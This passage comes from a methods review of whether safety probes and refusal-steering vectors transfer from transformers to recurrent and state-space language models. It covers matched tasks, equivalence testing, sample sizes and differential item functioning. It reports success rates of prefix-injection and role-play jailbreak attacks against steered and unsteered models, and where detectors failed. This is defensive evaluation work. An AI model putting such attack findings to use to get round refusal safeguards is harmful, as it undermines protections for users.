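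Both probes averaged 0.95 across the eight categories. The hardest category was discrimination, where Falcon-Mamba's own probe scored 0.78 and the transferred probe scored 0.75. The transfer can therefore account for only 0.03 of the drop in this category. Someone who compared 0.75 only with the perfect scores on the easier tests could mistakenly attribute a loss of 0.25 to the transfer.

The two probes also scored high or low on the same categories, with a correlation of 0.99. Discrimination is the only category far from a perfect score, so it could have produced most of that correlation by itself. Without it, the correlation was still 0.85 for the probe from Llama and 0.99 for a probe from Mistral, another transformer. When the researchers fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, pairing each Llama activation with the wrong Falcon-Mamba activation, the moved probe's AUROC fell to 0.33,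 so the result depends on a real correspondence between the two models.

Moving a direction can also save work when labelled examples are scarce. Bosco and Srinivasan compared a direction moved from Llama to Falcon-Mamba with one fitted directly in Falcon-Mamba. They gave both approaches the same number of labelled prompts, from 4 to 64, and tested them on a new category of harm. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the moved direction caught 74.2 per cent of the harmful prompts and the directly fitted one caught 62.8 per cent. The moved direction benefited from the much larger set of labels used to find it in Llama, which is also why it would be useful in practice. On familiar categories of harm, it did no better than the directly fitted one.

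Weak recall probably had little influence on these results, because the prompts were short and the probe needed only general information about whether a request was harmful. The results are good evidence that this kind of safety information exists in a similar form in both architectures, but they don't show whether a probe could still detect it after thirty pages of text.

### Steering refusals from the wrong measurement

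Bosco and Srinivasan's steering experiments are the clearest documented case of implementation mismatch. If a probe classified a prompt as harmful, their system added a refusal direction to the model's activations throughout the reply. This direction was the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones.

Bosco and Srinivasan estimated the steering direction from either a layer's fresh output or the residual stream and added it to either one, varying the two choices independently and keeping the size of the change the same. They tested steering against prefix injection, an attack that makes the model begin its reply with a set phrase. Without steering, the attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time on both Falcon-Mamba and Mistral. The table shows its success rates with steering.

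| Direction estimated at | Direction added at | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh output | Fresh output | 6% | 15% |
| Fresh output | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

The results depended heavily on where the researchers estimated the direction and hardly at all on where they added it. The small difference on Mistral between places to add it is within the margin of error. On Falcon-Mamba, steering failed completely when the direction came from the residual stream, the usual place in work on transformers, but made the model much safer when the direction came from the fresh output. Neither the architecture nor a missing skill therefore caused the failure, though a researcher who tried only the residual stream might have blamed the SSM. The residual direction also did worse on Mistral, which is a transformer.

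The results also depend on the strength of the steering. In a separate test with weaker steering, a direction estimated in the residual stream reduced attack success on Llama from 27.5 to 7.5 per cent without damaging the text. At twice that strength, the output began to break down. On Falcon-Mamba, the largest reduction at low strength was from 100 to 82.5 per cent. These tests used only 40 prompts per setting, but they suggest that the residual direction can work within a narrow range of strengths.

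Results for another steering method, conditional activation steering, show that the usual score can be misleading. The method takes its direction from the residual stream and steers only when a detector fires. When it was used on Falcon-Mamba, the attack success rate was 100 per cent for all three kinds of jailbreak tested, but only 9.5 per cent of the outputs were coherent. The rest was mostly repetitive text, which the automated judge counted as compliance. The method failed to produce refusals, but it didn't make the model carry out every harmful request.

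Smaller mistakes can have similar effects. Steering at two places in RWKV-6 at first seemed to have no effect, but the researchers later found that they had prompted the model without its usual chat format. With the right format, steering at both places reduced attack success. A report written before this correction could have presented the initial result as a failure of the method.

In Codestral-Mamba, a 7-billion-parameter model for writing code, a probe separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly, but steering never made the model refuse. Weak steering left its answers unchanged and stronger steering produced nonsense, whichever layers the researchers chose. Bosco and Srinivasan pointed out that the model had received little safety training and rarely refused anything before steering, so there was hardly any refusal behaviour to strengthen.

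This looks like a capability gap in which the missing skill is refusal. That is plausible because steering worked on Falcon-Mamba and on a second SSM that had learned to refuse. However, those two models use the first version of Mamba, while Codestral-Mamba uses Mamba-2. The best check would be to train Codestral-Mamba to refuse and then repeat the same steering.

### Limits of the refusal tests

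The steering results cover four types of architecture, but the models differed widely in how safe they were without steering. The table shows the percentage of prefix injection attempts that succeeded, with the direction estimated at the fresh output.

| Model | Type | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | SSM | 98.0 | 5.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Transformer | 98.0 | 14.0 |
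| Llama-3.1-8B | Transformer | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| RWKV-6 | Recurrent | 47.5 | 27.5 |
| Zamba2, attention layers | Hybrid | 31.7 | 0.0 |
| Zamba2, Mamba layers | Hybrid | 31.7 | 5.0 |

Steering lowered the rate by 93 points on Falcon-Mamba and by 25 on Llama, but Llama's rate could not have fallen by more than 25. These differences can't show which architecture responds better to steering. Bosco and Srinivasan made the same point and compared the models only on the pattern that a direction from the fresh output works better than one from the residual stream.

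The evidence for RWKV-6 is the weakest. It comes from only 40 prompts, and the margins of error for the results with and without steering overlap. In a separate test, the refusal direction reduced attack success from 47.5 to 17.5 per cent, but a random direction of the same size at the same place raised it to 82.5 per cent. Almost all of that output was coherent, so nonsense doesn't explain the increase. The refusal direction does have a specific effect, but almost any change at this point in the model seems to alter how it behaves.

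Tests that removed the refusal direction instead of strengthening it also suggested that the architectures share it, again with less certainty for RWKV-6.

RWKV-6 and Zamba2 each had only one version with safety training, so any result on them could come from that particular model's training. The SSM results are more reliable because the researchers repeated them on Falcon3-Mamba, a separately trained model.

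Steering can also fail on transformers, so a failure on a recurrent model is not necessarily due to recurrence. Against role-play jailbreaks, steering lowered attack success on Falcon-Mamba, a recurrent model, from 81.5 to 30.0 per cent, but raised it on Mistral, a transformer, from 63.5 to 78.0 per cent. Many of the steered replies on Falcon-Mamba began with a disclaimer and then returned to the harmful answer, and Bosco and Srinivasan thought that the same thing happened more strongly on Mistral. If Mistral had been the recurrent model, this result would have looked like evidence that steering requires an attention mechanism.

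The detector didn't transfer equally well either. On RWKV-6, it recognised every plain harmful request but none when the requests appeared inside a well-known role-play jailbreak. At Zamba2's Mamba layers, it flagged every harmless request in a jailbreak template, even after training on such examples, which had fixed the problem everywhere else. These failures matter for anyone who wants to use the system, but they concern the detector, not the refusal direction.

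A much simpler system, which sent a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fired, blocked as many attacks as steering did. On a difficult set of harmless prompts, it refused 47.5 per cent, compared with 46.3 per cent for steering. So the experiments also don't show that steering is the best defence. The practical benefit came from the detector, and the steering results mainly show that the refusal direction has a similar role in different architectures.

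### Features, circuits and facts

Other studies compare what happens inside the models without testing a safety method. They help explain why probes and steering transfer as well as they do, but most give little information about whether the untreated models have the same skills.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared a Pythia transformer with 160 million parameters and a Mamba model with 130 million, both trained on the Pile. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break down activations into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature might respond to a particular word, a punctuation mark or a topic. The researchers ran a million tokens of web text through both models and, for each Pythia feature, searched for the Mamba feature whose activity matched it best:

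$$\rho_i = \max_j \operatorname{corr}\left(v_i^{\text{Pythia}},\, v_j^{\text{Mamba}}\right)$$

Here *v* is the list of a feature's activations across all the tokens. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models trained with different random seeds and 0.81 between two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. So changing the architecture reduced the match only slightly more than retraining the same architecture with a new seed. Individual neurons showed almost no match between Pythia and Mamba.

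The matches varied widely around the average of 0.74. The best were mostly simple features that responded to a single token, such as a digit or a word ending. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, though lower correlations also appeared between the two Pythia models. The features that matter for safety, such as one for harmful intent, are probably complex, so the average is only a rough guide to how well they match.

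Wang and colleagues also studied how Mamba completes a word pair it has seen before, such as "Tim Rice" when "Tim" appears again. They replaced activations at particular points and checked which replacements made the model less likely to give the right word. The main lookup happened in layer 17 of 24. There, the short convolution combined the two words, and the layer wrote the result into its state one token later. The model then used that state to predict "Rice" when "Tim" reappeared. Transformers do something similar with two attention heads. The one-token delay agrees with later work on small Mamba models by Arora, Rathi and colleagues.

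Models with similar mechanisms may still perform differently. The main text of *Towards Universality* reports no task scores for the untreated models, so its results can't show how reliably either model performs this lookup. The results make it more likely that an interpretability method will find something recognisable in an SSM, but they can't replace a recall test.

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports how its models scored before they were modified, and these scores change the interpretation of one of its findings. The researchers removed parts of a 130-million-parameter Mamba model and of GPT-2 Small, a transformer of similar size, and tested both on facts such as the capitals of countries. Perplexity rose for all nine kinds of fact in Mamba, to almost six times its original value in the worst case,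 but fell for seven of the nine in GPT-2. The researchers concluded that Mamba stores facts in relatively few, overlapping parts.

But even before treatment, Mamba had lower perplexity than GPT-2 for all nine kinds of fact, so GPT-2 had less knowledge to lose. Removing the selected parts mostly improved GPT-2, which suggests that it didn't rely on them for these facts. The researchers had chosen Mamba's parts by how strongly they responded to the step size that controls its state, and transformers have no equivalent. The contrast between the models could therefore come partly from a capability gap in Mamba's favour and partly from an implementation mismatch in the transformer.

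Mohan and colleagues mention two earlier studies of Mamba, both from 2024. Sharma and colleagues looked for where Mamba stores facts, while Ensign and Garriga-Alonso removed components to see how information moves between layers. Locating or editing a fact in a model requires that the model already know it. Success rates on Mamba and on a transformer are therefore comparable only if each rate is based on facts that model could already recall.

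Mohan and colleagues designed their steering method to improve a model's abilities rather than its safety. It multiplies selected activations in one layer by two or five. They reported an average improvement of 8.27 per cent across seven SSMs and six benchmarks. Steering raised the small Mamba model's success rate at finding a hidden item in a text of about 1,000 tokens from 84 to 92 per cent, and its score on questions about a text from 66.7 to 76 per cent.

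Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent, so these gains need confirmation. It describes a gain of 17.5 per cent on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval as Mamba's largest, yet gives Mamba's average gain as 23.32 per cent. Elsewhere, it reports the same IFEval accuracy, 72.5 per cent, with and without steering.

If the gains in retrieval are real, they complicate safety tests of steering on SSMs. A steering vector meant to make a model more obedient could also help it find the rule in its prompt. The safety score would then rise even if the model was no more likely to obey the rules it retrieved.

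## Choosing tasks that both architectures solve equally well

The most direct way to rule out a capability gap is to test the safety method on matched tasks, on which both untreated models perform equally well within a margin the researchers state in advance. If a steering vector then works on the transformer but not on the recurrent model, a missing skill is unlikely to explain the difference.

### The procedure

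The law firm from the earlier example could proceed as follows:

1. List the skills that the method and the test need. For the confidentiality test, a model has to remember which clients the list marked, work out which client the question is about, and write a readable reply. The steering vector also needs some refusal behaviour to strengthen, which Codestral-Mamba seemed to lack.
2. Measure these skills on both untreated models, using harmless material of the same form. The firm could mark some clients as "local" instead of "confidential", keep the ten pages of correspondence, and ask whether a particular client is local.
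3. Keep the versions of the task on which the two models are equal within the margin. If they differ after ten pages of correspondence but not after two, the firm continues with two pages.
4. Apply the method to both models. The firm should choose the best layer and strength separately for each model, on prompts that it uses only for tuning.
5. Score both models with and without the method on new prompts.

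Checking each skill separately can miss small differences that add up. Suppose a test needs three skills, and the transformer manages each in 90 per cent of cases and the recurrent model in 85 per cent. If the skills fail independently, the transformer manages all three in 73 per cent of cases and the recurrent model in 61 per cent, so a gap of 5 points on each skill becomes a gap of almost 12 points on the test. The question about local clients largely avoids this problem because a model needs most of the skills at once to answer it.

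Researchers outside AI safety already screen tasks in this way. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) tested whether models still understand sentences while doing arithmetic. For each model, the researchers first removed the sentence types it understood less than 80 per cent of the time without the arithmetic. They removed two types for every model and three more for Gemma-3, so the models no longer took quite the same test. In a transfer test, it's better to drop a task for both models if either fails the check.

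### Equal averages can hide unequal skills

Matching the models by perplexity would be much less work, but it can miss a difference in recall, because perplexity averages over all tokens and few of them depend on recall. In the comparison by Arora and colleagues described earlier, RWKV was much worse at recall than the transformer, but its overall perplexity was only slightly higher, at 9.79 against 9.44.

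Matching models on a single benchmark can be just as misleading, because they may still differ widely on another. *Just read twice* compares a transformer and a Mamba model, each with 1.3 billion parameters and trained on the same 50 billion tokens. On TriviaQA, the transformer scored 56.6 per cent and the Mamba model 54.9. On FDA, which tests extracting details from documents, the transformer scored 83.7 per cent and the Mamba model 41.9.

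Two models can also reach the same total by answering different questions correctly. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 1,348 language models to 5,761 questions from BBH. Two of the models differed by only 14 correct answers in total, but on 2,158 questions one was right and the other wrong.

Web of Lies, a task within BBH, provides an extreme case. It has 122 questions whose answer is "Yes" and 128 whose answer is "No". One model got every "Yes" question right and every "No" question wrong, and another did the reverse. Their scores of 48.8 and 51.2 per cent would look matched at a margin of 5 points, but the first model seems to have answered "Yes" every time and the second "No".

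A safety test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests has the same weakness, because a model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing both score 50 per cent. Testers should compare the models on each kind of request separately. Equal safety scores before treatment also don't show that both models can do the task equally well. In the law firm's example, both untreated models scored 52 out of 100, even in the version where the recurrent model couldn't remember the list.

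### Hu and Frank's experiments on task demands

If the two models differ on a task, researchers can often change the task so that it no longer depends on a skill the weaker model lacks. This idea comes from developmental psychology. A young child may fail a reasoning test because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. Psychologists call such unrelated difficulties "task demands". Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, examined whether task demands hurt weaker language models more than stronger ones.

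A test with lower demands isn't simply an easier test. In a test of arithmetic, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while turning the sums into word problems adds a demand on reading. Hu and Frank wanted to change the demands and keep the underlying problem the same. They did this in four domains:

| Domain | Task | High-demand test | Low-demand test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Continue a pattern in a grid of digits | Write the digits | Compare the probabilities of given answers |
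| Reflective reasoning | Solve a puzzle with a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the tempting answer |
| Word prediction | Predict the last word of a passage | Measure the word's probability after a prompt that asks for it | Measure its probability directly after the passage |
| Grammar | Tell a correct sentence from an incorrect one | Say which sentence is better, "1" or "2" | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

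In one of the puzzles, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3.

In the two reasoning domains, Hu and Frank compared having a model write an answer with having it choose one. In the two language domains, they compared asking the model a question about language with measuring its probabilities directly. They tested 13 models from five families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters and no fine-tuning. For three of the domains, they measured the gap between the two tests in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where *p* is the accuracy. For word prediction, they used the difference in log probability.

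Models generally scored lower on the high-demand tests, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. The relationship with size was statistically significant for analogical reasoning, word prediction and grammar, although only narrowly for grammar (p = 0.046). It was not significant for reflective reasoning, where the larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer.

The Pythia models were an exception, because their gap hardly changed with size in grammar or in either reasoning domain. Hu and Frank suspected this was because Pythia was trained on far less data than the other families. On the high-demand grammar test, the Pythia and OLMo models did little better than guessing at any size, so they showed no improvement that could have narrowed the gap.

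Hu and Frank also tested a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on analogical reasoning and word prediction at ten points during its training. In both domains, the model showed the ability earlier on the low-demand test, and the effect of further training differed significantly between the two tests. They left out the other two domains because even the fully trained model did badly on the high-demand tests.

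Hu and Frank tested only transformers, varying their size and training, so it's an inference that adding a demand on recall to a test would lower scores more for a recurrent model with weak recall. The inference fits the earlier MMLU results, where the gap between SSMs and a transformer almost disappeared in the cloze format.

The experiments also don't show that choosing an answer is always less demanding than writing one. Hu and Frank compared the probabilities of answers that did not appear in the prompt, so the models never had to choose a lettered option from a list.

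### Changing the test

For multiple-choice questions, researchers can remove the list of options and score the full text of each answer. A long answer usually has a lower total probability than a short one, so Hu and Frank averaged over tokens for the puzzles. Using options of similar length also helps.

Even when the prompt still lists the answer options, scoring their letters instead of their full texts affects which questions a model gets right. Luo and colleagues gave 18 models the same prompts and scored them both ways. With letters, a model's accuracy depended more on which option was correct.

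Changing a task's format can affect some models more than others. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared multiple-choice questions about the news with the same questions in free-response form. Accuracy was 11 to 22 per cent lower in free-response form, depending on the model. Researchers who change the format therefore need to measure both untreated models again.

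Researchers can shorten the context, or repeat the rule beside the question so that the model doesn't have to retain it over the whole prompt. Repeating the whole prompt, as in *Just read twice*, is a cruder version. It raised Mamba's average on six recall-heavy tasks from 34.7 to 46.5 per cent. But the transformer also improved, from 47.8 to 57.8, so the gap shrank only from 13.1 to 11.3 points.

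The effect varied across tasks. On SQuAD, the gap fell from 9.6 to 4.6 points. On DROP, another reading test, it grew from 1.1 to 4.1 points because the transformer gained more from the repetition. A change that helps the recurrent model can therefore widen the gap on a task where both models had performed about equally well.

A low score on a recall check sometimes has nothing to do with memory. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) used a task in which the model has to compare each item in a sequence with an earlier one. The weakest model scored at most 20 per cent when the earlier item was two or three steps back, and the researchers concluded that it hadn't understood the task. An easy version, with only one or two items to remember, can show whether a model understands the task.

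Measured accuracy also depends on how the final answer is extracted from a model's text. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), Singh changed only the software filter that does this, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent. If one architecture tends to phrase its answers differently, a strict filter could make equally capable models score differently.

### Testing for equality

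When researchers compare the scores of the two untreated models, a common mistake is to run an ordinary significance test and treat a non-significant difference as proof that the models are equal. Suppose the transformer answers 45 of 50 recall questions correctly and the recurrent model answers 40. The difference is not significant (p is about 0.16), but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 4-point advantage for the recurrent model to a 24-point advantage for the transformer, so the true gap could be large. A test with only ten questions would have been even less likely to detect such a gap.

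An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the true difference Δ is at least as large as the margin *m*, and the researchers have to reject it:

$$H_0: |\Delta| \ge m$$

The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests. One checks that the transformer isn't better by *m* or more, and the other checks the same for the recurrent model. If each test uses a 5 per cent level, this is equivalent to checking that the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −*m* and +*m*.

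A difference can be statistically significant and still be small enough to ignore. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models on Korean and English versions of the same kinds of puzzle, with an equivalence margin of 10 points. Four models showed a significant difference between the languages, but it never exceeded 4.8 points, and all four passed the equivalence test.

Whether two models count as equivalent depends on the margin of difference allowed, so researchers have to fix that margin before they see the results. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), five of ten pairs of models were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in prediction loss, and all ten were at 0.03. A researcher who chose between these margins afterwards could report either result. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original and found no numerical margin stated in advance for any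 of them.

Transfer tests have no standard margin. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) set its margin at twice a tolerance it had measured across a model's best layers. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points and repeated the test with 3 and 7 to see whether the answer changed.

The two-step formula for rules in a prompt suggests another approach, since it implies that a 5-point difference in recall can cause at most a 5-point difference in the final score. A 5-point margin is therefore tight enough if the method scores 30 points lower on the recurrent model, but too loose to support any conclusion about a 6-point difference.

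### The number of test items

Equivalence tests need more items than most transfer tests have used. Suppose both untreated models have a true accuracy of 90 per cent. The researchers choose a margin of 5 points and a 5 per cent level, and want an 80 per cent chance of passing if the models really are equal. The formula in Sealed Envelope's *Power (sample size) calculators*, a planning tool for clinical trials, gives the number of items for each model:

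$$n = \frac{2\,(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 90 \times 10}{5^2} \approx 617$$

The value 1.645 corresponds to the 5 per cent level, and 1.282 corresponds to a 10 per cent chance of failure on each side, because two equal models can fail the test by chance in either direction. The formula reproduces a published example from UC Davis Health, in which a success rate of 85 per cent and a margin of 10 points require 219 participants per group.

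Singh's formula puts the whole 20 per cent on one side, which changes 1.282 to 0.842 and gives about 445 items. With that many items, two equal models would pass only about 60 per cent of the time, so the larger number is safer to plan with.

With 617 items per model, the confidence interval extends about 2.8 points on either side of the observed difference, so the models pass at the 5-point margin only if that difference is below about 2.2 points. With 50 items per model and accuracies around 90 per cent, the interval extends almost 10 points on either side, so even identical scores couldn't show equivalence at the same margin.

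A stricter margin of 3 points raises the requirement to about 1,710 items. The requirement also rises if the models aren't exactly equal. With a true difference of 2 points and a margin of 5, the researchers would need roughly 1,240 items. If the test requires three separate skills, and each is checked independently with an 80 per cent chance of passing, the chance that all three checks pass is about 51 per cent. This is another reason to prefer one harmless task that combines the skills.

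The calculation assumes that the items are independent. Six hundred questions about the same 20 client lists provide less information than 600 questions about different lists, because a model that misreads one list may get all 30 questions about it wrong.

It also assumes that each model gets its own set of items. Language models can all answer the same questions, and the number needed then depends on how often exactly one of the two models is right. For two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time and fail independently, this is expected on 18 per cent of the questions, and the requirement is still 617. If it happens on 10 per cent, about 340 shared questions are enough. Singh found large reductions of this kind in the number of questions needed for compressed models, but a model and its compressed copy probably fail on the same questions more often than a transformer and an SSM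 do.

### Selecting on noisy scores

Keeping only the individual questions that both models answered correctly does not produce a matched test. Suppose the transformer can recall a marked client in 95 per cent of cases and the recurrent model in 80 per cent, and success on any particular question is a matter of luck. Out of 1,000 questions, both models answer about 760 correctly. They have perfect scores on those 760, but on new questions of the same kind they will again score 95 and 80 per cent.

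This is regression to the mean. Items that researchers select for an unusually good result tend to give a more ordinary one the next time. Researchers may not notice the problem if they reuse the same prompts, since a model without random sampling will usually repeat its answers. But the safety test adds a method and changes the wording, and either can alter which questions the model gets right. Even very small changes to a model can do this. Singh looked at 145 cases in which a compressed model had exactly the same score as the original, and in 128 of them the two got different questions right.

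Choosing whole tasks is safer, but small samples cause the same problem. If the transformer's true accuracy is 90 per cent on each of 40 candidate tasks and the recurrent model's is 80 per cent, a test with 50 questions per task will show an observed difference of 5 points or less on about nine of them by chance. If researchers kept those nine tasks, the true gap on each would still be 10 points.

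An equivalence test with enough items would reject most tasks that the two models do not solve equally well, but with a 5 per cent error rate it could still pass about two of 40 tasks whose true difference is exactly at the margin. Researchers should therefore test both models again without the alignment method, using fresh items from the tasks they kept. The last step of the procedure already includes this, because it scores both models with and without the method.

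### Tasks that are too easy

Two models can also look equal because the task is too easy for both. If each recalls every name from a list of five, the scores don't reveal that one would start to fail at ten names and the other at 200. The model closer to its limit is more likely to fail if the steering vector slightly disturbs its memory. Researchers can find each model's limit by lengthening the list until it starts to make mistakes, then run the safety test well below the lower limit.

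Easy tasks also need the fewest test items to establish that two architectures perform equally well. At 98 per cent accuracy and a margin of 5 percentage points, the formula gives only about 135 items, although its approximation is less reliable so close to 100 per cent. A margin in percentage points can also hide a large difference in failure rates. For example, a model with 93 per cent accuracy fails three and a half times as often as one with 98 per cent.

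The safety score also needs room to change. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter et al., 2026) examined HELM Safety, a public collection of safety benchmarks with results for 81 models. On three of the four datasets about refusing harmful requests, the average pass rate was between 92 and 94 per cent, and almost every model passed almost every item. A method could hardly improve such scores on either architecture, so comparing its effects would show little difference even if it worked on only one. The fourth dataset, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67 per cent.

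Researchers should look for tasks where both models do well on the harmless skill check but have plenty of room to improve on the safety behaviour.

### Checking individual questions

A task can be matched overall and still contain questions that are unusually hard for one architecture. Psychologists who design exams look for such questions by testing for differential item functioning (DIF). A question shows DIF when people from different groups who have about the same knowledge and skill perform very differently on it (Zieky, 2003, *A DIF Primer*). The analysis usually matches people by total test score, so a lower overall score in one group is not DIF.

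To apply this to architectures, suppose researchers give a test to 60 transformers and 60 recurrent models, divide the models into a low-scoring and a high-scoring band, and look at two questions. One tests general knowledge, and the other tests recall of a detail from earlier in the prompt.

| Question | Band | Transformers correct | Recurrent models correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Low | 8 of 20 | 16 of 40 |
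| General knowledge | High | 32 of 40 | 16 of 20 |
| Detail from the prompt | Low | 12 of 20 | 16 of 40 |
| Detail from the prompt | High | 36 of 40 | 14 of 20 |

On the general knowledge question, 67 per cent of the transformers and 53 per cent of the recurrent models answer correctly. But within each band the two architectures have the same success rate, 40 per cent in the low band and 80 per cent in the high one. The overall gap exists only because more of the transformers are in the high band, so the question shows no differential item functioning (DIF). On the question about the prompt, the recurrent models are 20 percentage points behind in both bands, so that question does show DIF.

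The Mantel-Haenszel statistic combines the bands into one odds ratio:

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_k a_k d_k / n_k}{\sum_k b_k c_k / n_k}$$

In band *k*, *a* transformers are right and *b* are wrong, *c* recurrent models are right and *d* are wrong, and *n* is the total number of models. A value of 1 means no difference between matched models. The general knowledge question has a value of exactly 1. For the question about the prompt, the calculation is

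$$\alpha = \frac{12 \times 24/60 + 36 \times 6/60}{8 \times 16/60 + 4 \times 14/60} = \frac{8.4}{3.07} \approx 2.74$$

The natural logarithm of 2.74 is about 1.01. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American exam developer where Zieky worked, sorts questions into categories A, B and C, from little or no DIF to the most. According to *Mantel-Haenszel DIF and PROX are Equivalent!*, category C starts at 0.64 on this scale, but the data must also make a value below 0.43 unlikely. With only 120 models, the estimate is too uncertain for that, so the question falls into category B. Zwick (2012), in *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures*, found that the rule for category C often misses DIF even in large samples, so an unflagged question may still be a problem.

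A flagged question may still be a good one. Zieky gives the example of a mathematics test with many algebra questions and a few on geometry. The total score mostly reflects algebra, so people with the same total may differ in geometry, and the geometry questions can show DIF even though they are fair. Similarly, a question that needs recall will stand out in a test that mostly measures knowledge. If the safety method needs recall in actual use, the question belongs in the test, and removing it would hide a real weakness.

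Stewart and colleagues ran into this problem with HarmBench. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models that had similar overall refusal scores, and 13 of 398 items showed differential item functioning (DIF). HarmBench mixes direct harmful requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. When the researchers matched the models separately within each type, only one item still showed DIF. The overall score may therefore have been the wrong mixture of behaviours to match on. But the narrower scores could also have hidden real differences between the developers, because the researchers calculated them from the same items they were checking.

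Exam designers reduce this circularity by removing the flagged questions from the total score, matching people again and repeating the analysis. Zwick found that this helps when most of the DIF favours the same group, but can make detection worse when the DIF is balanced between groups. Recall questions would probably all disadvantage recurrent models, so the step seems worthwhile here.

Removing every flagged question from the test itself may not be practical. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared language models' results in English and ten other languages on MGSM, a set of mathematics problems. On average, 48.3 per cent of the questions it checked showed differential item functioning (DIF). A test that lost nearly half its questions might no longer measure the same thing.

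The larger obstacle is the small number of suitable models. DIF compares groups, so researchers can't calculate it from one transformer and one SSM that each answer a question once. Stewart and colleagues required at least eight models per developer and didn't claim that this was enough. Few recurrent models have had safety training, and different sizes or checkpoints of one model are not independent samples. For now, DIF is more useful for checking the skill tests, which can include many base models, than for comparing safety scores.

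With only two models, researchers can still split the results by features they chose in advance, such as the correct answer, prompt length and the position of the rule. Splitting by correct answer would have exposed the two models that each got only one kind of answer right on Web of Lies.

### Long prompts

Tasks that a transformer and a recurrent model perform equally well will usually be short, because the recall gap tends to grow with the length of the prompt. If the law firm cuts the correspondence from ten pages to two, it can test whether the steering vector works on a recurrent model that remembers the list, but not whether the assistant is safe with the ten-page files its lawyers use.

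Matching can also make a method look more transferable than it is. Suppose a method relies on attention to keep a rule influential over a long conversation. With two pages of text, the rule is still close to the question, so the method may seem to work on both architectures. It would fail only on longer prompts, which the matching removed because the recurrent model's recall had started to decline at that length.

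The firm could therefore run the harmless check and the safety test at several lengths, such as two, five and ten pages. It can compare the steering vector's effects directly at the lengths where the untreated models perform equally well. At the other lengths, it has to estimate how much of the difference comes from recall. Hybrids should be easier to match at longer lengths, though the hybrid may be the stronger model there, as Olmo Hybrid was on long RULER prompts.

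## Separating capability from method effect when tasks cannot be matched

With ten-page files, the law firm can't match the two models on recall, so it has to estimate how much of the difference in safety scores comes from the recall gap.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks and recommends testing supporting skills, such as background knowledge or following an output format, separately and adjusting the main score for them. Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Both matter even more after an adjustment, because each adjustment adds error.

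### Comparing gains

The simplest adjustment is to subtract each model's untreated score and compare the gains:

$$g = s_{\text{with method}} - s_{\text{without method}}$$

Suppose a steering vector raises the share of correct refusals from 50 to 80 per cent on a transformer and from 5 to 20 per cent on a recurrent model. Which model gained more depends on how the researchers measure the gain:

| Measure | Transformer | Recurrent model |
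|---|---|---|
| Rise in percentage points | 30 | 15 |
| Rise in log-odds | 1.39 | 1.56 |
| Success rate multiplied by | 1.6 | 4 |
| Reduction in failures | 60% | 16% |

The transformer gained more by the first and last measures, and the recurrent model by the other two. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example of how comparing gains can depend on the measure. On a 100-kilometre trip, driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes at a starting speed of 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes at 60 km/h.

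Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, worked out when such comparisons are meaningful. In the memory experiments he discusses, psychologists measure how often people answer correctly but want to know how much information those people have kept. Without knowing how the two are related, psychologists could read the same data as showing that one group forgets faster, that the other does, or that both forget equally fast. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, list yes-or-no outcomes and scales with a floor and a ceiling among the cases where this problem arises, and most safety scores have both features.

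Switching to log-odds also assumes a shape for the curve, so it doesn't solve the problem. The assumption would be reasonable for a vector added just before the output, which would change the log-odds between two answer letters by a fixed amount whatever the starting probability. It's harder to justify for a vector that passes through twenty more layers, or for a rule in a prompt. Percentage points are the right choice for an operator who wants to know how many failures the method prevents, but they don't show which architecture responds more strongly.

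Some conclusions hold under any rescaling that keeps the scores in order. If the vector raises the transformer's score and lowers the recurrent model's, for example, the two effects will still go in opposite directions. Loftus also includes the case where the method changes one model's score and leaves the other's exactly the same, so "the method does nothing on the recurrent model" is a safer claim than "the method does less". A score stuck at zero is an exception, since the vector may have made refusals more likely without producing any.

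With three models and three strengths of steering, researchers can sometimes rule out equal effects even when no lines cross. Here are the numbers from one of Loftus's examples, relabelled as scores in per cent:

| Model | No vector | Weak vector | Strong vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Hybrid | 45 | 50 | 65 |
| Recurrent | 10 | 35 | 55 |

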